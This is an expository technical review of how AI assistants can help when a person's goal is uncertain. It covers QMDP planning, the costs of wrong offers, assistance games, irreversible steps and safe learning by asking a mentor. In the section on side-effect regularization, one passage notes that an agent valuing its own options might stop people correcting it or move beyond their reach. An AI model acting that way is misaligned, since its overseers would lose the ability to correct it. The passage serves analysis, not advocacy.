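Fern and colleagues tested short-sighted assistants on 12 computer-science graduate students. The assistants used versions of the QMDP rule instead of the rule in the theorem, so the results don't test the entropy limit directly. The researchers measured savings in actions against the fewest a person could have taken unaided, not the number people actually took without help.

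In the "doorman" task, a person crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold and had to open a door to leave each square. The assistant could open one door per turn, and opening a wrong door didn't penalize the person. One version of the assistant saved 55% of the person's actions and another saved 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. It couldn't have saved every action because the person always opened the first door.

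Some people followed a fixed route whatever the assistant did, which violates the condition that people accept useful help. The assistant still saved about half the actions when people took longer routes than necessary.

In the kitchen task, people prepared one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could open shelves, fetch ingredients, and mix, heat or bake them, and could take several actions in a row. One version waited until it was nearly sure of the recipe and saved 54% of the person's actions. A version that acted more readily saved 64%.

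The researchers then added deeper search and tested it on simulated people. At each step, the search sampled one or two possible outcomes.

| Search | Doorman: actions saved | Seconds per action | Kitchen: actions saved | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 0.03 | 63.8% | 0.01 |
| Depth 2, one sample | 58.8% | 0.10 | 62.8% | 0.05 |
| Depth 2, two samples | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.19 |
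| Depth 3, one sample | 60.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.17 |
| Depth 3, two samples | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 1.00 |

The deepest search in the doorman task saved another 8 percentage points but took about 84 times as long. In the kitchen task it made almost no difference. The doorman result probably overstates the benefit, because the simulated people followed the same model of behaviour that the search used to predict them.

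The third test used records of 810 requests to open or save a file in one of 226 folders. The Windows default took 2.6 clicks on average. An existing program that suggested three folders once reduced the average to 1.37. Fern and colleagues' assistant revised its suggestions after each click and also considered folders that the person had never used, which reduced the average to 1.23 in simulation.

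### When a wrong offer takes time to reject

Suppose an accepted offer saves a person one minute and a rejected one wastes $c$ minutes. The proof's limit on the number of rejections still holds, and each rejection now loses the person $1+c$ minutes compared with perfect help, so the expected regret is at most $(1+c)H$. But the assistant may be worse than no assistant. On the three folder screens, it makes an average of 0.875 good offers and 0.875 bad ones. If a bad offer wastes two minutes, the person loses 0.875 minutes on average.

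Horvitz's threshold for acting, described earlier, solves this problem for a single offer. The assistant should make the offer only if the chance of acceptance exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is two-thirds here. On these screens it would stay silent and could still learn by watching.

Measurements from programming tools show that rejecting help takes time and attention. Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, gave 18 programmers an assistant that sometimes stepped in without being asked. Of 398 such interventions, the programmers used 53% and ignored or failed to notice 35%. The other 12% disrupted the programmers, who stopped to look, found the help useless and dismissed or undid it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the disruption at 4.6 for an assistant that stepped in without showing where it was working, and at 1.6 for one that waited for a request. Programmers understood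 the unrequested help faster, but they didn't finish their tasks significantly sooner.

The timing of an offer also matters. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day field study of 15 professional developers, which recorded 229 unrequested offers. Developers opened 52% of the offers that appeared just after they committed a finished piece of code. After they rejected an AI edit, they opened only 31% and dismissed 62%. They were least willing to look at another offer just after a rejection, even though in the helper-action model that is when the assistant has just learned the most and its next offer should be better. One developer compared an offer at that point to advertising.

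People may also reject help without reading it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) tested delays before a coding assistant showed suggestions to nine active users. When suggestions appeared at once, people accepted 4.9% and rejected 8.3% unread. With a delay that adapted to recent acceptances, they accepted 18.6% and rejected 0.36% unread. An assistant that follows the greedy rule may wrongly rule out the true goal after an unread rejection, because the person never judged whether the suggestion suited that goal.

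A person may spend a long time on help they end up rejecting. According to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers using early-2025 AI tools spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. One spent at least an hour on an AI attempt before undoing all of it.

### When people accept bad suggestions

If someone accepts a wrong offer, the assistant counts a success and removes the true goal from its list. The proof then fails, because it assumes the true goal stays on the list. The assistant's score is also misleading, because every accepted offer earns a point in the model.

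In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues asked 180 people to judge a language model's plans for everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or buying earbuds. People accepted unchanged 61% of the correct plans and 39% of the plans that broke a requirement shown on the screen. If a plan is equally likely to be right or wrong, acceptance raises the probability that it is right only from 50% to 61%, whereas in the helper-action model acceptance would be conclusive.

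Asking people two clarifying questions about their preferences made them more likely to accept both faulty plans (52% accepted) and correct ones (76%). They also spent less time reading, 55 seconds instead of 81. They were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the plan that a question had covered (60%) than one elsewhere (43%), even though the questions were about preferences and the faults broke stated requirements. A question can therefore do some harm even when its answer improves the plan, and the usual value-of-information calculation leaves out this harm.

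The doorman task avoided this problem because people knew which door they wanted. Someone who consults an assistant because they don't know the answer lacks that protection. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard reasoning questions with a language model over five conversations. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time in the fifth, and a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people didn't learn whether to trust the model, and the figures were 38% and 48%.

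Giving people more information about a system's advice doesn't necessarily help them judge whether it is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays didn't make people better at this. The system's advice was correct three times out of four. Across different displays, people followed correct advice in 68% to 77% of cases but overrode incorrect advice in only 35% to 44%.

Bad advice can also leave people worse off than no advice, even if they are free to ignore it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's answers were almost always wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly. When they could ask the AI, they answered 10% correctly, while their average confidence rose from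 30 to 76 out of 100. A small payment for right answers and an equal penalty for wrong ones raised accuracy with AI to 17%, still well below the 33% without AI under the same incentives. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. The AI was wrong by design, so these figures don't show how often ordinary advice does harm.

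### When people adapt to the assistant

In an assistance game, unlike in the hidden-goal model, the person may try to inform the assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version of such a game. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see and takes one action. The assistant responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper provides efficient learning methods for the person and the assistant. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

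The 63% again comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's policy pairs each of the person's actions with a response, and the person can choose the pair that best suits the current preference. An extra pair therefore helps only when it suits that preference better than the existing pairs do. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The guarantee applies only if the person also follows the prescribed learning method, rather than adapting in their own way.

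### When the person can't ignore the help

The kitchen assistant violated the condition that useless help is harmless, because its actions changed the kitchen. If it fetched the wrong ingredient, the person had to put it back. The greedy argument can still hold if the person can always undo a wrong step and the assistant learns from this that the step was wrong. If undoing a step adds at most $c$ to the regret, the expected regret is at most $(1+c)H$, the same limit as for offers that take time to reject.

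Some steps have no such limit on the harm they can do. Fern and colleagues barred the kitchen assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl because pouring is irreversible. It could mix and bake only what the person had already poured. Suppose an assistant could pour either of two ingredients, each equally likely to be the right one. The entropy limit means it would make at most one mistake, but it would still spoil the dish half the time.

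## What is lost by assuming that doubt about the goal will soon clear up?

The assistants in the doorman and kitchen experiments used versions of the QMDP rule, so they planned as though they would know the person's goal after the next step. This assumption is rarely true, but it makes planning much easier. On many tasks it does little harm, because people keep acting and their actions reveal what they want.

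### Why the rule never pays for an answer

Written out in full, the rule's score for an action is

$$Q(b,a)=\sum_g b(g)\Big[R_g(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_g(s')\Big],$$

where $R_g(s,a)$ is the immediate reward if the goal is $g$, and $V_g(s')$ is the value of continuing perfectly from state $s'$ with that goal known. Nothing in the formula depends on what the assistant will observe. In the exact planning equation, the assistant must choose one continuation for each belief it might hold. Here it gets the best continuation for every goal, which would be possible only if it could tell the goals apart.

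The QMDP score can therefore be too high but never too low. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) places it between the true value and the value of knowing the goal from the start. For the trip with two turns left, the true value is 87, the QMDP score is 97, and the value of knowing the goal is 100.

Suppose someone wants one of two doors opened, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Opening the right door earns 10 points, opening the wrong one loses 100, and opening either door ends the task. Asking which door is right loses 1 point and always gets a true answer. Waiting loses no points but reveals nothing. With two turns left, the actions compare as follows.

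| Action now | QMDP score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Open either door | −45 | −45 |
| Ask | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 |

The rule therefore waits. With more turns, it would repeat the same calculation and keep waiting until the turns ran out. It earns 0 of a possible 9 points, however long the task lasts. It would also score asking at 9 if the answers were random.

The rewards in this example come from the "tiger problem", a standard test in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. *Convex Is Back* (2025) also uses this test. The original problem has no option to wait, so the only alternative to opening a door is to listen for the tiger. The QMDP rule does listen at first, but only because opening a door looks worse.

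*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls the assumption crude and the resulting policies inherently suboptimal. The second claim is too strong, because an action with an inflated score can still be the best one available.

### People reveal their goals by acting

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied the QMDP rule, also called hindsight optimization, to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks while the robot adds its own movements. Because the person steers throughout, the robot gets evidence about the goal without having to look for it. A planner that valued information might move the arm to wherever the person's steering would reveal most about the goal, even against the person's wishes. Javdani and colleagues expected people to find that frustrating.

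The usual alternative is for the robot to predict the goal first and help only once it is confident in the prediction. A robot using the QMDP rule can help sooner. If two objects are both ahead of its hand, moving forward helps with either, so the robot does so even when they are equally likely goals. If its hand is directly between the objects, no movement brings it closer to both, so the robot waits for the person to steer.

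Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested this with 23 people who used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food. The predict-first method helped for only 31% of the time. It took 29 seconds on average to predict the goal confidently, and by then people had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down. With the QMDP rule, people finished faster, succeeded more often and steered less than with the predict-first method or no help. They also preferred it to the predict-first method.

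In an easier task, ten people grasped objects faster and with less steering under the QMDP rule, but felt less in control. One said the robot seemed to have "a mind of its own". They tended to prefer the predict-first method, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The feeding robot also sometimes misjudged where a bite was. When people tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept pulling it back to the wrong place. More evidence wouldn't have solved this, because the correct position wasn't among the robot's possible targets.

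None of these experiments included a planner that deliberately sought information. They show that helping with several goals at once can beat waiting for a confident prediction, but they don't measure how much worse the QMDP rule performs because it ignores the value of information.

A robot that learns from movement must also avoid treating its own movements as evidence. If it moves the hand towards a cup and then takes the hand's approach as a sign that the person wants the cup, it will become increasingly confident in its first guess. Javdani and colleagues avoided this by updating the robot's belief about the goal only from the person's joystick input.

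### Keeping likely goals within reach

The QMDP rule also gives weight to less likely goals whose loss would be serious. Suppose a person wants a blue gem with probability 2/3 and a green one with probability 1/3. Unlocking one door lets them reach the blue gem in 5 steps but makes the green one unreachable, which counts as 50 steps. Unlocking another door lets them reach either gem in 7 steps. The expected number of steps is 20 for the first door and 7 for the second, so an assistant following the rule unlocks the second, while one that planned only for the more likely goal would unlock the first.

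The example simplifies one in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024). The paper's assistant, CLIPS, infers a person's goal from both actions and instructions. It uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with a given plan would be to say particular words, and the QMDP rule to choose how to help. The paper compares CLIPS with an assistant that draws one goal at random from the same probabilities and plans for that goal alone. In the paper's version of the gem problem, this second assistant unlocked the unsafe door 66% of the time.

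Both assistants were tested on 30 problems in the gem game and 25 simulated household tasks. Precision here is the share of an assistant's choices, such as which key to fetch, that were correct.

| Measure | QMDP rule | One sampled goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gem game: precision | 97% | 91% |
| Gem game: relative length of plan | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Household tasks: precision | 87% | 59% |
| Household tasks: relative length of plan | 1.00 | 1.22 |

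In these runs, the assistant stopped updating its belief after the last instruction. Under the same restriction, a version that saw the person's actions but not their words had a precision of 43% in the gem game, compared with 88% when it could keep learning from later actions. This is direct evidence that a person's continued activity can make up for an assistant's failure to seek information.

The QMDP rule did worse than sampling a goal in the one gem problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, because it confidently gave the wrong help while the sampling assistant sometimes gave the right help by chance. All these comparisons also used a simulated person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant facing more uncertainty should plan to gather information, for instance by asking questions.

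Sometimes an assistant can hedge by doing only part of a job. The household helper in *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) scores each piece of help by multiplying the steps it would save by the probability that the person needs it, then subtracting a penalty for the helper's effort. When it can tell that someone is laying a table but not which table, it hands them the plates instead of guessing. It sped up tasks more than a helper that planned for the single most likely goal, including in a test with ten human players.

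### When no human move can correct the robot

The methods so far treat a person's actions as unintentional evidence of the goal. In an assistance game, the person may also choose actions to inform the robot. Finding the best pair of strategies is then hard in general, because the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the person chooses actions.

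Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse a small game of this kind. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places a third block, then the robot places a fourth. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

The robot first interprets the person's move in the standard way, as if the person were working alone. Someone who wants the low shape has to place the block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could place it in either position, so the robot assumes they do each half the time. If the robot starts with probability $b$ that the person wants the low shape, a block at the side raises it to

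$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This is an "inference ceiling". Assuming the person is more rational can't raise the belief any further, because a perfectly rational person could make the same move under either goal. In general, if the true goal allows $k$ equally good moves and the other goal allows $m$, including those $k$, the ceiling is $mb/(mb+k(1-b))$. When both goals allow the same moves, $m=k$ and the ceiling is $b$, so the robot learns nothing.

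If $b$ is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief in the low shape. After the person places a block at the side, that belief rises only to 40%, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes the tall shape. A person who wants the low shape therefore has no way to get it. The QMDP assumption fails here because the person's move doesn't remove the robot's doubt about the goal, and the robot's next block finishes the structure.

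### Reading a move as a deliberate signal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the ceiling by having the robot imagine a person who thinks about how a robot will respond. This person expects a robot that interprets moves in the standard way and usually picks the response it thinks best. With a starting belief of 25% and one setting for how often that robot makes mistakes, the person's expected points are as follows.

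| Person's goal | Start at the side | Start on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape should now start on top, because that makes the goal clear and the robot less likely to make a mistake. Only someone who wants the low shape should start at the side. A robot that expects people to reason this way can treat a block at the side as conclusive evidence that the person wants the low shape, whatever its starting belief. It then adds its own block at the side and completes the low shape.

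This solution is optimal for the whole game in a class that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable. Such a game meets two conditions:

- Every goal has at least one best signalling move, and no two goals share one.
- Signalling is free, so the person and robot can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

No strategy can earn more than one that starts with knowledge of the goal, so a pair that earns this much must be optimal. In these games, the assumption that one step will settle doubt about the goal is exactly right. The algorithm checks both conditions, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of possible moves for each player.

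The method depends on small differences in value. If the imagined robot never made mistakes, and started with a belief below 1/3 that the person wants the low shape, it would build the tall shape after either move. Someone who wanted the tall shape would then have no reason to prefer one move, so the move would no longer signal which shape they wanted. The real person also has to choose carefully. If people who want the tall shape start at the side 36% of the time, and people who want the low shape do so only 74% of the time, a side block raises the robot's belief in the low shape from 25% to just 40%. If those rates are 6% and 99%, it rises to 86%.

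The experiments had no human participants and consisted of calculating the robot's belief for a range of starting beliefs $b$ and levels of human rationality. As the simulated person became more rational, the robot's belief levelled off at $2b/(1+b)$ under the standard interpretation. When the robot treated moves as signals, its belief approached certainty, even from a starting belief of 1%.

One objection is that people may not be signalling at all. Earlier alignment researchers questioned treating people's actions as signals because this can be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, whether or not the model is accurate, it makes the robot respond more to what people do. This gives people more control over the result and makes the robot less likely to persist in an overconfident guess.

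The reply is right about control, but that control can make the robot less accurate. Suppose people act as if they were alone, and 25% of them want the low shape. A robot that uses the standard interpretation always builds the tall shape and is right 75% of the time. A robot that treats moves as signals satisfies everyone who wants the low shape but only half of those who want the tall one, so it is right 62.5% of the time. If only 1% want the low shape, the figures are 99% and 50.5%. People might learn to signal after seeing the robot's mistakes, but the calculations don't test that.

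### Planning with more goals than moves

If there are more goals than moves, one move can't distinguish every goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger assistance game, in which a person builds a house in Minecraft and the assistant can't see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and about 20,000 possible actions, though the players can use only a small share of the actions at any moment. They gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

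AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a system that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The network predicts which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, and how much reward will follow. During the search, the assistant simulates an action by the person and uses that action to update its prediction of the house, so it can plan for doubt that clears up gradually.

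Laidlaw and colleagues first tested it with a simulated person who imitated human players, on houses the assistant hadn't seen in training. They compared it with PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error without searching ahead.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
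| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with three different assistants, without being told which assistant was which. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, an expert human 4.0, and a model trained to imitate a human assistant 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones.

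These results show that an assistant can give useful help with an enormous number of possible goals, but they are weaker evidence for the value of looking ahead. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so any benefit from search must have come during training, when the network learned to imitate the search's choices. PPO was also trained to maximize long-term reward, so its poor results don't show that a short-sighted objective was the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO did poorly because it had to learn to predict the goal and choose actions at the same time, from very noisy rewards, whereas AssistanceZero learned to predict the goal separately.

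A comparison with a QMDP assistant that uses the same goal predictor would show how much planning for gradual learning adds, but the main comparisons don't include one. Such an assistant might do well in this game, because people reveal more of the design with every block they place and either player can break a misplaced block.

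## What changes when a step cannot be undone?

A step is irreversible if it permanently removes options that the person had before. Deleting a file that has no backup is irreversible, whereas misplacing a block in Minecraft wastes only a few moves. An assistant that chooses one step at a time can leave the later loss out of its calculation, or it can count the loss correctly and still act too soon.

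### The price of deciding now

Suppose a person's disk is nearly full and an assistant could delete a folder of old recordings. Deleting it now is worth 3 points, but there is a 20% chance that the person will need the recordings, in which case losing them would take away 10 points. By next week the person will know whether they need them. Deleting the folder then is worth only 2.5 points, because the free space comes later.

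| Plan | Not needed (80%) | Needed (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 3 | −7 | 1 |
| Never delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete next week without finding out | 2.5 | −7.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait, then delete only if not needed | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |

The immediate-reward rule counts only the 3 points and deletes the folder. It would do the same if the recordings were worth 10,000 points.

A more careful assistant subtracts the average loss of 2 points and correctly finds that deleting now nets 1 point on average. It chooses to delete because never deleting nets 0, but it hasn't considered waiting, which nets 2. If the other figures stay the same, deleting now beats never deleting whenever the possible loss is below 15 points, and waiting beats deleting now whenever the possible loss is above 5. So for any possible loss between 5 and 15 points, the assistant makes the wrong choice because it leaves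 out waiting, even though it calculates the average correctly.

Economists met this problem in decisions about developing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that the usual comparison of average costs and benefits undervalues leaving the land alone for now. The missing amount is the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the gap between waiting and the better of the two now-or-never choices, which is 1 point for the folder. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses a stricter definition that isolates the value of learning:

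$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v_{\text{delete}},v_{\text{keep}})\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[v_{\text{delete}}],\mathbb{E}[v_{\text{keep}}]\big).$$

Here $v_{\text{delete}}$ and $v_{\text{keep}}$ are the values of deleting and keeping the folder next week. In the first term, the assistant chooses after finding out what the person needs, while in the second it has to make one choice for both cases. The difference is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. It can never be negative, because an assistant that learns something can always ignore it. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the difference also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

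The stricter figure is useful when the assistant may not learn the answer in time. If the chance of finding out by next week is $q$, waiting is worth $0.5+1.5q$, which is better than deleting now only if $q$ is above one third. If the assistant will learn nothing more, the quasi-option value is zero and it should delete the folder today. The value is also zero if no answer would change the decision. For example, if the recordings were worth only 2 points, the assistant would delete them next week even if the person needed them.

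A backup also removes the reason to wait. If the person can restore the folder with 1 point of effort, deleting now is worth 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points.

The QMDP rule waits in this example, which is right if the person will know by next week. If they won't, waiting is worth 0.5 points, but the rule still scores it at 2.

Waiting can do permanent harm too. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. If a full disk had a 15% chance during the week of destroying unsaved work worth 10 points, waiting would be worth 0.5 points and deleting now would again be better.

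It is less clear how much quasi-option value matters in practice, because the OECD chapter found few attempts to measure it. One study, by Bulte and colleagues (2002), found that it justified preserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. An assistant may likewise gain more from better estimates of the 20% and the 10 points than from a more precise calculation of the value of waiting.

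### Why the greedy guarantees do not apply

The proof of the 63% guarantee assumes that the best policy would lose nothing by running after the greedy one. Deletion breaks this assumption. The best policy for the folder is to find out whether the person needs it and then act. If the greedy policy has already deleted the folder, the best policy can no longer earn its 2 points.

No smaller percentage can be guaranteed either. If the recordings are worth 14.9 points, deleting now nets 0.02 points, which beats never deleting but is only 1% of the value of waiting. That share approaches zero as the loss approaches 15 points. With a loss of 100 points, the immediate-reward rule averages −17 points, which is worse than never deleting.

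Limiting the number of wrong offers doesn't help either, because a single mistake can do all the harm, as the kitchen assistant's pouring showed.

### Keeping options open until the goal is known

The folder example has only two possible outcomes. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies the general case, in which an assistant has to act for a while before it learns what the person wants. In the paper's "delayed-specification" games, the person reveals the whole goal at some random time $t$. Until then the assistant learns nothing about the goal, and its actions don't affect when the goal is revealed. Similarly, a taxi driver without a passenger doesn't know the next destination but can wait somewhere convenient for many likely customers.

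After the reveal, the assistant simply pursues the goal. Before it, the best policy maximises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\bar R(s_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t)\big].$$

In the first term, $\bar R(s_i)$ is the reward in the state after $i$ steps, averaged over the possible goals, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The second term measures the options that remain. POWER is the reward the assistant could earn from a state onward if it learned the goal there, averaged over the possible goals. The factor $1-\gamma$ puts the two terms on the same scale.

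Suppose an assistant is tidying a desk while the desk's owner is away. Shredding the loose papers makes the desk tidier than stacking them, which is worth 1 extra point a day until the owner returns and says which papers matter. But shredding also reduces what the assistant can do for the owner afterwards by 6 points on average. Ignoring discounting, the assistant should stack the papers if it expects the owner back within six days. If the owner will never return, only the tidiness matters. If every available action leaves the same options open, the actions don't differ in how much they limit later help, and the assistant can choose by average reward alone.

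When the reveal is certain to come right after the next step, the QMDP rule is the best policy. The games extend that rule to cases where the uncertainty lasts longer.

The calculation becomes much easier if the person has the same probability $p$ of revealing the goal at every step. Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant can then treat the period before the reveal as an ordinary planning problem with no hidden goal. The reward for each state is

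$$(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\bar V(s),$$

where $\bar V(s)$ is the average, over the possible goals, of the best value achievable from that state. The discount factor falls to $(1-p)\gamma$. With $p=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one now. An assistant can thus be fairly short-sighted about the period before the reveal, provided its score for each state includes the options that remain there.

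The researchers tested a related method in two small grid worlds. One agent maximised only its stated reward, which it received for reaching a goal square. A second agent was also penalised whenever an action changed how well it could pursue 20 randomly chosen goals, compared with doing nothing. The researchers then calculated how well each agent would do if it learned the true goal after ten steps.

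In the first world, a careless route pushed a crate into a corner, where it stayed for good. The agent with the penalty did better on 78% of 1,000 random goals. In the second, a careless route bumped into a person walking back and forth, and the agent with the penalty did better on only 49%. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. The agent with the penalty led by 472 points in the first world and 495 in the second when the true goal specifically punished the side effect, and trailed by only 2 and 20 points when the true goal rewarded it.

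Preserving options can also be dangerous, because an agent that values its own ability to pursue goals might stop people from correcting it or move where they can't reach it. The model rules this out by assuming that the person gets to reveal the goal whatever the agent does.

### Why trial and error fails

Many systems learn by trying actions and repeating those that turn out well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows why this can't work for irreversible steps, with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The system can't tell which is which until it tries one, and then it is too late to use what it learned.

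Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that the agent returns to its starting point after each attempt, and others that it can always get back to any earlier state. Still others measure only how well the agent acts in the situations it reaches. By that standard, an agent trapped where every action is equally bad is acting perfectly.

The usual target, that the average loss per step approaches zero, is also too weak because it still allows an occasional disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. They aim for the agent's total extra risk, compared with a mentor's, to approach zero as the task gets longer.

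The agent can ask a mentor for help at any step, as a robot might ask the surgeon supervising it. The mentor then shows what they would do in the current situation, so the agent learns about dangerous actions without trying them. It never sees how risky its own actions were.

To avoid asking every time, the agent must apply old answers to new situations. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. The theory assumes that, for some constant $L$,

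$$\big|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

If the agent does in $x$ what the mentor did in $x'$, the extra risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

### Why a mentor and similarity are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that these two ingredients are not always enough. In the worst case, if an agent asks the mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer, it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

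Their proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and the mentor's choice in one section gives no clue about any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with $L=1$. The wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025%. The agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about half the time. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, it has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

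The solution is to assume that the mentor follows a rule from a known family that isn't too flexible, so that answers in some situations help to predict answers in others. The formal condition is that the family has a finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has a finite VC dimension and the situations don't cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of action the family can produce.

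The agent then works as follows.

1. It gives a weight to each candidate rule. At randomly chosen steps it asks the mentor, and it lowers the weight of any rule that would have chosen differently.
2. In each new situation, it uses the weighted rules to propose an action.
3. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor gave that same action as an answer. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor and does as the mentor does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

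The third step requires the mentor to have taken that same action, because a similar situation in which the mentor did something else is no evidence that the proposed action is safe. Learning from the mentor limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity test limits the risk from each one. The total extra risk falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

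This agent never works out what an action will lead to, so all the foresight comes from the mentor's choices. A short-sighted policy can therefore handle irreversible steps safely if it copies someone who has already taken the future into account.

### How many questions does safety require?

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward when actions determine later states. The agent and the mentor start in the same place and then move separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret grows at every later step.

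The proof splits regret into two parts: the loss from ending up in worse states, and the loss from choosing worse actions in whatever state the agent has reached. If the total extra risk in the catastrophe problem is at most $\delta$, the first part is at most $T\delta$, because a wrong turn can lose at most one point on each of $T$ steps. The second part is at most $\delta$. Since $\delta$ shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, total regret grows roughly as

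$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

That is slower than $T$, so the average regret per step approaches zero. The limit on the number of questions grows at the same rate, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. The table shows how gradual this is, ignoring constant factors in the limit.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed for the share to fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
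| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

A description of someone's files or medical history has far more than two dimensions, so the guarantee alone wouldn't free a practical assistant from constant supervision. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect an agent that started with recorded examples to need far fewer questions.

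The other assumptions are also demanding. The agent must see everything relevant about its situation and measure similarity perfectly, but reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. The mentor must always be available. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be equally reckless.

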